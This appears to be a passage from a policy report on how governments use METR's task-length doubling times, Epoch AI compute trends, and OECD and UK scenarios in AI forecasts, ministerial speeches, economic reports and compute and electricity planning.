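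The October update also gave officials early evidence that growth in time horizons was speeding up. Between January and August 2025, the 50% horizon of the best systems rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours, which is equivalent to doubling about every 4.4 months. This is a rough estimate because it depends on only two points, but METR's later estimates of recent growth also put the doubling time below seven months. The February 2026 edition still based its projections to 2030 on a seven-month doubling time, the average since 2019. An official who had read both documents might reasonably have expected AI systems to complete day-long tasks sooner than the newer one suggested.

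Key Updates help keep the International AI Safety Report current between annual editions. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so by December 2026 all of its evidence is at least a year old. Readers who use it now need to check newer figures themselves, especially for anything that was changing quickly at the cutoff.

### How the OECD built its scenarios

The Safety Report's section on 2030 also includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios in full in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine scientists, extrapolated trends and asked an OECD expert group to comment on the results. They used evidence available up to October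 2025.

The scenarios range from a plateau at about the 2025 level to AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues describe each one with nine capability scores, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every measure. If progress accelerates, the best systems reach 5 on seven measures by 2030 and 4 on the two concerning robots and physical work. The scenario scores are hypothetical and are meant to illustrate what each future might look like.

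Much of the data comes from Epoch AI and METR. Hobbs and colleagues use Epoch AI's estimates of growth in compute, training data, cost and power, and its analysis of whether growth can continue until 2030. Their figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, the Epoch AI researcher who helped write the Safety Report. For task lengths they use METR's results in seven areas, including software, mathematics and self-driving cars, and give each scenario a different assumption about the doubling time. For software, the results at a 50% success rate are:

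| Scenario | Assumption about doubling | Task length in mid-2030 | Equivalent in human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Half a working day |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | About 6 working days |
| Progress continues | Every seven months | 24 days | About 3½ working months |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than 1 month | More than 4 working months |

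The last column is needed because the OECD counts 24 hours of work as a day. Hobbs and colleagues treat a month as about 730 hours (43,830 minutes), while METR uses 167 working hours. Eight doublings of GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes give about 585 hours, or 24 days of round-the-clock work. Readers who assume eight-hour days will underestimate the length of the projected tasks by a factor of three. On the same trend, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a normal working month in about spring 2029, more than a year before the date of the scenario.

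The paper also gives two figures for GPT-5's horizon, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. METR's original result was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so "217" is probably a miscopied "2:17". The error does not seem to have affected the software projections, which match the correct figure.

The choice of success rate explains another apparent contradiction in the Safety Report. The key points extend the seven-month trend to tasks lasting "multiple days", while the OECD scenario where progress continues extends the same trend to tasks lasting a month. The key points use METR's 80% horizon, and the OECD's calculations use the 50% horizon, which is about five times longer. The Safety Report does not give a success rate when it describes the scenario, so readers cannot easily reconcile the two projections.

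### How much weight the scenarios can bear

The projection for accelerating progress is extremely sensitive to its assumptions. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less time, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 70 months:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite task length in about 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop the calculation at one month because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. They also acknowledge that the 10% figure is "relatively arbitrary". This scenario would occur in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster. The calculation shows what acceleration could mean but isn't evidence that it will happen.

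Part of the slowest scenario is already out of date. It assumes that AI time horizons on software tasks will level off at about four and a half hours, twice GPT-5's. Cotra reported a METR estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 whose entire 95% interval was above that level. AI progress could still stall before 2030, as Hobbs and colleagues allow, but at a higher level than they described.

The OECD assigns no probabilities to its scenarios because it considers the future too uncertain. This avoids making a guess look like a measurement. But a ministry with limited money and staff has to weigh the scenarios somehow when deciding how much to spend on each. If the OECD doesn't supply probabilities, officials will use their own, often without writing them down. The interviews help a little, since the experts' expectations for 2030 mostly fell between slower progress and continued rapid progress, though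 all of them thought a wide range was plausible.

These interviews are not independent of the Safety Report. Bengio was one of the nine scientists interviewed, and six of the others were senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition. An eighth works at AISI, which helps run the report's secretariat. The report's writing team also gave the OECD feedback on its paper.

National governments also write their own scenarios. The UK's Government Office for Science worked with AISI and the technology department on *AI Scenarios 2030*, which updates a set from 2023. The office wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared starting point for testing policies, and warns that they are not predictions. Shared scenarios make it easier for departments to compare plans, but if the scenarios leave out an important possibility, every department may miss it.

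### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess evidence for all member states. Its first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, came out in July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel covers a much wider range of subjects than the Safety Report, including agriculture, education, human rights and child safety. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its focus to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition had covered.

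The panel's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio adds that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so it is not fully independent of the Safety Report either.

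Both documents also describe the difficulty of making policy before the evidence is clear. The Safety Report warns that governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. In presenting its findings, the UN panel stresses the danger of waiting, since clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

The panel plans to publish an annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Between reports, it will issue shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects, much like the Safety Report's Key Updates.

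## Task-length doubling times in government statements

The International AI Safety Report and the OECD both projected AI progress to 2030 from METR's March 2025 estimate that task lengths double every seven months. When the Safety Report came out in February 2026, METR's newer data gave a doubling time of about four months, and in November the estimate fell to about 3.6 months. Liz Kendall, the UK's Technology Secretary, has twice quoted four months in speeches, but that figure seems to come at least partly from a government study of hacking tasks. These estimates cover different periods and tasks, and they lead to very different forecasts over a few years.

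### METR's estimates since March 2025

| Published | Doubling time | Models covered | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | About 170 |
| January 2026 (Time Horizon 1.1) | About 4 months | Recent models | 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks |

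METR changed its test tasks in January 2026 because models were becoming too capable for them. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, which made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported that the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

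Seven months is an average over six years, while four months describes only the recent part of the trend, so the new figure did not show that the old one was wrong. METR had already suggested in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points. The two versions are also hard to compare because METR did not re-estimate models from before 2023, and it warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

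Even the new tasks soon became too easy, and small choices in the analysis mattered more as models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure. In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Earlier models changed less, so the correction would have slightly slowed the measured growth. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a warning about measurements above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that this version of the chart ended there.

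The November update by Kinniment and colleagues replaced it. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and task lengths are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

News coverage has already mixed up the versions. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. An official who relied on either article would conclude that the growth rate had barely changed since 2025, although METR's headline estimate of the doubling time had almost halved.

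### What the difference means by 2030

The table shows how the Safety Report's 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes would grow from January 2026 at each of METR's three rates.

| Doubling time | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2030 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 hours | 5.4 hours | 58 hours | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | 4 hours | 32 hours | About 2,000 hours | Late 2028 |
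| 3.6 months | 5 hours | 51 hours | About 5,200 hours | Mid-2028 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the estimates behind it use different success rates. But METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so mixing the two rates probably matters less than the choice of doubling time.

At the slowest rate, AI in 2030 could do tasks that take a person about a week and a half, and at the fastest, tasks that take about two and a half years. These lengths differ 90-fold, but the dates when AI could do a month-long task differ by less than two and a half years. A ministry that wants to know roughly when to be ready can therefore tolerate more error in the estimated rate than one that needs to know what AI will be able to do in a particular year.

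The same is true of errors in the starting point. If the 30-minute figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the dates would move by 23 months with a seven-month doubling time and by 12 months with a 3.6-month doubling time.

Results so far in 2026 fit the faster estimates better. In January, Cotra predicted the best result at the end of the year, starting from a 50% time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra guessed 24 because growth might have sped up, and put the 80th percentile at about 40. Doubling every four months would give 40 hours, about what METR reported for GPT-6 Astra in November. The match isn't a clean test, because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

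### AISI's measurements of hacking tasks

The UK government also makes its own measurements. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to a "narrow" set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It mostly reports the horizon at an 80% success rate.

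AISI first estimated in November 2025 that task lengths were doubling every eight months, and it published this figure in December. In February 2026 it calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The earlier estimate used even fewer models, so part of the drop may reflect better data rather than faster progress.

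AISI gives each model a simple set of tools and only 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in its larger simulated attacks. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Extra tokens help recent models more than older ones, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth. It also had few long tasks to test them on. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the results do not establish the limits of either model.

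As a cross-check, AISI calculated the doubling time at an 80% success rate from METR's software results for the same period. It got 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included. AISI and METR use different tasks, so this is useful support, but it isn't fully independent. Both use the same method, test many of the same models, and rely on experts' guesses for the length of many tasks.

AISI also shows how to state a time horizon in full. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task, provided the tasks are similar to those in AISI's narrow suite. That is too much detail for a minister's speech, so a speechwriter has to decide which parts to cut.

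### Kendall's two speeches

On 28 April 2026, Liz Kendall told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, that AI progress was speeding up, "with AI model capabilities now doubling every 4 months instead of every 8". She gave no source. Six weeks later, in a speech to London Tech Week, she said "some model capabilities" were doubling every four months.

| | RUSI, 28 April | London Tech Week, 9 June |
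|---|---|---|
| What is doubling | "AI model capabilities" | "some model capabilities" |
| Rate | Every 4 months "instead of every 8" | Every four months |
| What AISI had measured | Length of narrow cyber tasks at 80% success, doubling every 4.7 months | The same, plus two models well above the trend |
| What AISI had published | The 8-month estimate | Probably both estimates |

AISI's page on the 4.7-month estimate has no date, but it uses a METR result for Mythos Preview that METR added to its public chart on 8 May. The page therefore probably appeared after the RUSI speech. Anyone who checked AISI's published work on 28 April would have found the eight-month doubling time but not the four-month one.

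Kendall's department runs AISI, so her speechwriters could have seen the February estimate, which AISI describes as internal. If they used it, they rounded 4.7 months down to four. Over two years, task length grows 64-fold with a doubling time of four months and about 34-fold with one of 4.7 months. They might instead have taken four months from METR's data and eight from AISI's. That would be a worse mistake, because they would have presented a difference between software and hacking tasks as an acceleration.

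The bigger problem in April was the phrase "AI model capabilities". AISI had measured one narrow skill, and the length of the tasks models could complete had doubled, not their ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, which counts as nearly four doublings, takes almost no extra ability.

It was also unclear whether progress had sped up in general. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where AI companies can train models on answers that a program can check. It found no similar acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, though it had too little data from before reasoning models to be sure.

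Kendall's June wording, "some model capabilities", fixes most of this with one extra word. She also dropped the comparison with eight months. Listeners still can't tell which capabilities she meant or what doubling means, but the June wording is a fair short description of what AISI and METR had found. She could have given a fuller description in almost as few words by saying "the length of hacking tasks that AI can do in our tests is doubling about every five months".

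In the RUSI speech, Kendall also forecast that, if the trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours what takes software engineers weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every four months would bring that to about 540 hours, or more than 13 working weeks, by the end of 2027. Doubling every eight months would still bring it to two working weeks. The forecast was therefore fairly cautious for self-contained software tasks at a 50% success rate, and the November results are consistent with it. The time horizon does not measure whether AI would finish such tasks in hours, but this is plausible for shorter projects because AI agents usually work faster than people.

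Kendall used these figures to argue for investment in British AI companies and closer work with allies. In the RUSI speech, she rejected calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests. In the United States, advocates have used the same kind of evidence to argue the opposite. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development, including advocacy by Senator Bernie Sanders. White House economists have cited METR's older seven-month figure.

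AISI tracks the doubling time to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on security. A figure for hacking tasks is more useful for this work than one for AI in general.

### How firm the doubling time is

About nine months after the original study, one of its main authors at METR wrote a note to correct common misreadings. The author still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months and by the projection that AI would reach month-long tasks around 2030. But the author warned readers not to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, because the uncertainty for a single model is far larger.

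ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis supports the same conclusion. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised models' horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in how long people take on tasks widened the confidence intervals by 14%, but the doubling time barely changed with either adjustment.

The doubling time is less reliable if METR's errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that, because there are so few human completion times for the longest tasks, a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the longest tasks really take half as long as METR assumes, and the times for short tasks are correct, the measured growth includes one doubling too many. The horizon doubled about ten times between 2019 and 2025, so removing one doubling would raise the doubling time from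 7 months to about 7.8. For a trend of four doublings in 16 months, removing one would raise it from 4 months to 5.3.

The newer estimates are therefore more fragile than the old one, even though they describe current progress better. Growth could also be faster than they suggest. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but lacks the data to test this. If METR did, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than it recorded.

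Extrapolating the trend adds further uncertainty. METR's original analysis found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later analysis using Time Horizon 1.1, found four reasonable curves that fit the data about equally well but produce very different forecasts. METR's limitations note gives an example from the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing the setting for how quickly each new doubling gets easier can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

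### From test tasks to real work

METR says a two-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can handle any two-hour job, as many readers assume. It gives several reasons, the simplest of which is the success rate. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. An employer could delegate a lot of this work if they knew which tasks were in each group, but would otherwise have to check everything.

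Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. METR's 80% horizons are less useful for judging such work than they seem, because METR calculates them from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can become less steep, and the model's 80% horizon can fall. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

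Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models were bad at reading the screen. Its researcher estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee was about two minutes. These figures are about a year old and models have improved since, but they show why a finance ministry can't apply a software figure to the whole labour market.

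Software engineering itself is often messier than METR's tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with the messier half of its original tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. That is a fair criticism of METR's estimates of how capable models are at a given time, and METR reports that agents do worse on messy tasks. It is a weaker criticism of the trend, since models can start with a low success rate on messy work and still improve quickly.

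In its November update, METR tried to measure how well models do work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Officials do not yet have a doubling time for tasks like these, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends for them will remain difficult to establish.

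OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap could come from the conversion, because Naam reconstructed the METR-style horizons from each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index instead of using direct METR measurements.

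A constant 33-fold gap would delay forecasts for real work by about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by nearly three years if they double every seven months. Governments could allow for a constant delay, but Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the doubling time for real research work is longer than any figure METR or AISI has published, and adding a fixed delay to the forecasts won't correct them.

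## National AI strategies and government economic reports

White House economists use data from Epoch AI and METR as early signs of how AI may affect the economy, because productivity statistics take years to reflect a new technology. Planners in other governments use similar figures to argue for more computing capacity. Governments usually use the figures to help justify a policy and rarely to decide its size.

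### The Council of Economic Advisers' paper

The Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists who advise the US president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026. The paper is about whether AI could make some countries pull far ahead of others, as the Industrial Revolution did. Eight of its 14 charts use Epoch AI's data and a ninth uses METR's.

| Subject | Source | The Council's wording | What the main text omits or changes |
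|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI | "an average of about 4-fold per year" since 2010 | The slowdown at the frontier around 2018 |
| Cost of training | Epoch AI | "2.4x per year" from 2016 to 2024 | Later becomes "annually doubling costs" |
| Price per token | Epoch AI | Falling "at least 9x per year, and up to 900x" | Attributes the variation to the model, while the cited article's title refers to tasks |
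| US share of AI computing | Epoch AI | "about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity" | The data cover only 10–20% of the world total |
| Large US models | Epoch AI, via Our World in Data | 154 systems "of size about equal to GPT-3" | The chart counts every system above 10²³ FLOP |
| Task length | METR | "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years" | The tasks are in software, and the success rate is 50% |

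The Council puts some of the missing details in chart titles and notes, including METR's success rate and the coverage of the computing data. If the data cover 15% of the world's capacity, they directly show only that the United States has at least 11% of it. The real share may well be close to 74%, but only if the missing clusters are spread among countries as the known ones are.

The restated cost figures also differ from the originals. Growth of 2.4x a year multiplies costs by about 1,100 over eight years, whereas doubling every year multiplies them by 256. The compute figure is more accurate, since Sevilla's estimate for all notable models since 2010 was 4.1x a year. The Council also writes that training compute has grown more than a billionfold since 2012, which would require growth of nearly 5x a year. The two figures are compatible because the larger one comes from comparing the biggest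 recent models with those of 2012, rather than from following the average.

The Council keeps several useful qualifiers. It warns that scaling laws, the observed link between more compute and better models, could stop holding. It also cites METR's finding that AI agents struggle with long sequences of actions and can't fully replace even a remote executive assistant.

The Council reused the paper almost word for word as chapter 5, "The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence," of the White House's 2026 *Economic Report of the President*. The chapter has the same charts, policy conclusions and seven-month doubling time, although in January METR had put the recent doubling time at about four months. Two small changes make the evidence harder to trace. The chapter omits a note that pointed readers to Epoch AI's list of indicators, and it credits a chart of AI companies' revenue only to Epoch AI,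 while the January version also credited four news outlets.

### Trends as leading indicators

The Council would most like to have data on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. But productivity gains can take years to appear, because companies need time to adopt a technology and reorganize around it. The Council notes that many of the gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. A government that waited for productivity data might therefore act a decade or more too late.

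The Council instead tracks investment, the performance of AI models, and adoption. It expects more investment to produce better and cheaper models, more people to use those models, and AI companies' revenue to rise as a result. It compares these measures to housing starts, which analysts use to predict the wider economy.

Tracking task lengths is a sensible way to watch a new technology, but comparing them to housing starts overstates how well tested they are. Analysts can check housing starts against many past recessions and recoveries, while nobody has yet been able to check whether longer task lengths predict higher productivity. The Council itself quotes Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

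Published estimates of AI's long-run effect on GDP range from about 1% to more than 45%. The Council argues that AI investment "seemingly" rules out the lowest few estimates, because it raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But that rate adds only about 0.65% over six months, less than the lowest estimate in the Council's table. The Council also treats early investment as evidence of the long-run effect, although building a data centre raises GDP during construction whether or not the finished building makes anyone more productive.

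The Council could have made more use of METR's trend in its discussion of jobs. The Council expects AI to create jobs in the long run, as earlier technologies did, with two possible exceptions, one of which is that AI learns to work as independently as people do. METR's time horizon is one of the few measures of progress towards that point, so the chart that supports the Council's optimism about growth could also be used to check whether its optimism about jobs still holds.

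### Whether the policies follow

The Council's policy section promotes tax breaks for investment, faster permits for data centres, deregulation, more energy production and trade deals. The trends support the general claim that AI is important and changing quickly, but they give much less support to these policies.

The evidence of American leadership mostly dates from 2024 and early 2025, before President Trump signed the main tax law and the order on permits in July 2025, so it can't show that either one worked. The estimates of the policies' effects come from the Council's other studies. For example, the Council expects the tax law to raise investment by 7–10%. A 10% rise in AI investment would equal about six weeks of growth in training costs at 2.4x a year. The comparison is rough because the Council's estimate covers the whole economy, but it suggests that the trend matters far more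 than the tax law.

Faster permits for data centres are the most closely connected to the figures, because companies will need more data centres if compute keeps growing. But a growth rate doesn't show that permits are the main obstacle to building them, and none of the indicators is relevant to the proposed rule that government contractors' AI systems be free of ideological bias.

The evidence that countries will diverge is also mixed. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, though the Council also reports an estimated $56 billion of Chinese public spending in 2025. It cites a Microsoft estimate that Israel's best models are only 11 months behind the best American ones. Israel ranks last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, as METR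 estimates, a model 11 months ahead can complete tasks about three times as long. If every country improves at that rate, the lead stays at 11 months.

The Council mostly leaves out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the intellectual work people do, because its effects would be too different from anything economists have studied. This keeps the analysis manageable, but the Council estimates the benefits of deregulation to 2045, and AI could change greatly well before then. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the METR chart, had a time horizon of about five hours. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month in late 2028. A model with that horizon wouldn't be AGI, but it would be very different from the technology the Council analyses.

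Five months later, British officials drew a much more worrying conclusion from some of the same data. GO-Science cites METR's task lengths and Epoch AI's compute data, and warns that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervene. The two governments largely agree on the trends. The Council's paper covers growth and competition and doesn't discuss misuse or loss of control, while GO-Science examines both benefits and harms.

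### The UK's twentyfold target

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford wrote at ministers' request, recommends expanding the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, at least 20-fold by 2030. Clifford argues that Britain must "run to stand still". According to a footnote, this "assumes compute requirements continue to grow at 4x per year". The footnote cites no source, though Epoch AI's 2024 estimate is a likely one.

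The target doesn't follow from the assumption, because requirements that grow 4x a year would rise 20-fold in a little over two years and about a thousandfold in five. Elsewhere in the plan, Clifford uses an even faster rate. He writes that frontier models in 2024 took 10,000 times as much compute as those in 2019, and that similar growth is likely by 2029.

| | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
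|---|---|---|
| Target for the AI Research Resource | 1.8x | 20x |
| Assumption in Clifford's footnote | 4x | 1,024x |
| Growth in frontier training compute, 2019–2024, according to Clifford | 6.3x | 10,000x |

Cost better explains the target of a 20-fold expansion. Clifford expects each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing power by 2030, so a 20-fold expansion would need about two and a half times the spending, while keeping up with growth of 4x a year would need 128 times the spending. Clifford also gives a more modest aim, to let researchers train several AI models a year on reasonably modern equipment. That aim doesn't depend on how fast the largest companies are growing, and a 20-fold expansion might be plenty for it.

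The UK government accepted the target for expanding computing capacity in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, calling the expansion critical "if the UK is to keep pace" as compute needs grow. Six months later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) described an increase from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second), at a cost of more than £1 billion. If the whole expanded system trained a single model at 40% of its rated speed, it would take about 34 days to match the compute used for Grok 4, released in July 2025. It would probably take longer in practice, because ratings for AI computing often assume less precise arithmetic than training uses.

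The roadmap also contains an unsourced claim that demand for compute at the frontier "is set to increase 10,000 times by the end of the decade". That is 5.3x a year over five and a half years, within Epoch AI's range for frontier language models. Clifford had described 10,000-fold growth in training compute as likely, but the department restated this as a definite rise in demand. Ministers had already accepted the 20-fold target by then, so the figure could only help to justify it.

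Applications from users are better evidence for how large a public system should be. In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* reported more than 200 requests in three months for over 67 million hours of chip time, enough to keep about 7,600 chips busy for a year. Applicants may ask for more than they need, but their requests concern the British system rather than the world's largest training runs. The department doesn't plan a full review of the roadmap until 2030, but it can still use this information for the phase that begins in 2027, which includes about £750 million of the planned expansion.

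Clifford's other argument doesn't depend on an exact growth rate. He calls investment in AI an "asymmetric bet" because preparing too little seems much riskier than preparing too much, and better infrastructure would be useful even if progress slowed. This is a reasonable argument for some extra capacity, but it becomes weaker as the bill grows, and a minister can't use it to decide whether to multiply capacity by 10, 20 or 100.

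Australia's strategy has less to do with the AI forecasting groups' trends. Its December 2025 plan focuses on data centres, according to Clifford Chance's *Australia's National AI Plan 2025* (2026). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources promoted the planned strategy with an estimate that AI and automation could add up to A$600 billion a year to GDP by 2030. The estimate is background, since it gives a reason to pay attention to AI but doesn't imply any particular amount of computing. In the Australian Academy of Science's statement *National AI plan highlights the critical role of Australian science* (2025), the academy's president welcomed new research funding but thought the plan fell short on computing infrastructure.

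### Planning with scenarios

Planners can use a growth rate, but not scenarios, to calculate how much of something to buy and when. Scenarios are useful for testing whether a purchase would still make sense if the future turned out differently.

GO-Science built its scenarios from six uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It gives each scenario a score from 1 to 5 on each of them. The five scenarios share three levels of capability:

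| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little economic gain, and limited job losses |
| Open Frontier | The same | Cheap open models spread, and so does malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom with many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread job losses, with profits mostly going abroad |
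| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and severe risks from systems that pursue their own goals |

The pairs of scenarios are the most useful part. A planner with only a capability trend couldn't distinguish Slow Burn from Open Frontier, but the two have very different consequences for Britain's supercomputers. In Slow Burn, a shortage of compute doesn't hold back adoption, so extra public capacity might be poor value. In Open Frontier, international conflict disrupts the supply of chips, so a country would benefit from having bought early.

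GO-Science recommends testing each policy against all five scenarios and noting where it fails. Officials can also work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, or ask how a sudden shock would affect their plans. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies. Like the OECD's scenarios, they have no probabilities.

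The Department of Health and Social Care tested its own strategy against only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It assumed that advanced AI would arrive and asked how well the health service would cope. This saves time, and recent progress makes the assumption fairly safe, but the department left out the two scenarios most likely to reveal that it was relying too heavily on future AI.

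Scenarios still depend on trend data and can go out of date too. GO-Science describes METR's results as one source among many and warns that they don't measure messier work or adoption. It repeats METR's seven-month doubling time in one place, but elsewhere reports that task lengths rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. In its slowest scenarios, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take an experienced person days. Twelve hours is already a day and a half of work, though at a 50% success rate, so AI may well pass the low end of that range long before 2030.

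GO-Science also tells officials to choose measures that would show which future they are heading towards. The Council's indicators could help. METR's and Epoch AI's data might show whether progress is slowing or speeding up, but they couldn't distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, because AI is equally capable in both. Planners would need figures on hiring, wages and where the profits go to distinguish those two.

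## Electricity and data-centre projections in national planning

Electricity planners need quantitative AI forecasts because they have to decide how many power plants and transmission lines to build. They also have to decide years ahead. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments on energy, reports in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that a new gas turbine can take around five years to arrive and that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

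There are two main ways to project how much power AI will need. One estimates how much power the chips will draw. The other starts from the data centres that developers have asked to connect to the grid or have begun to build. Some of these projections use Epoch AI's trend data, but the main official ones rely mostly on commercial data about chip sales.

### From chips to megawatts

The basic conversion is:

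peak power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

For example, xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and other building loads add another 10–30%. With 10% for the building, the total is 1,540 watts per chip. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (a research body for the electricity industry) wrote with Epoch AI, rounds this to 1,500:

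100,000 chips × 1,500 watts = 150 megawatts (MW)

That is about seven times the power OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Megawatts measure how much power a site can draw at once, but annual electricity use also depends on how hard the servers work. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that servers training models work at 80% of their capacity on average. For inference, which means running finished models for users, it assumes 20% in 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours. An idle server still draws 20% of its rated power.

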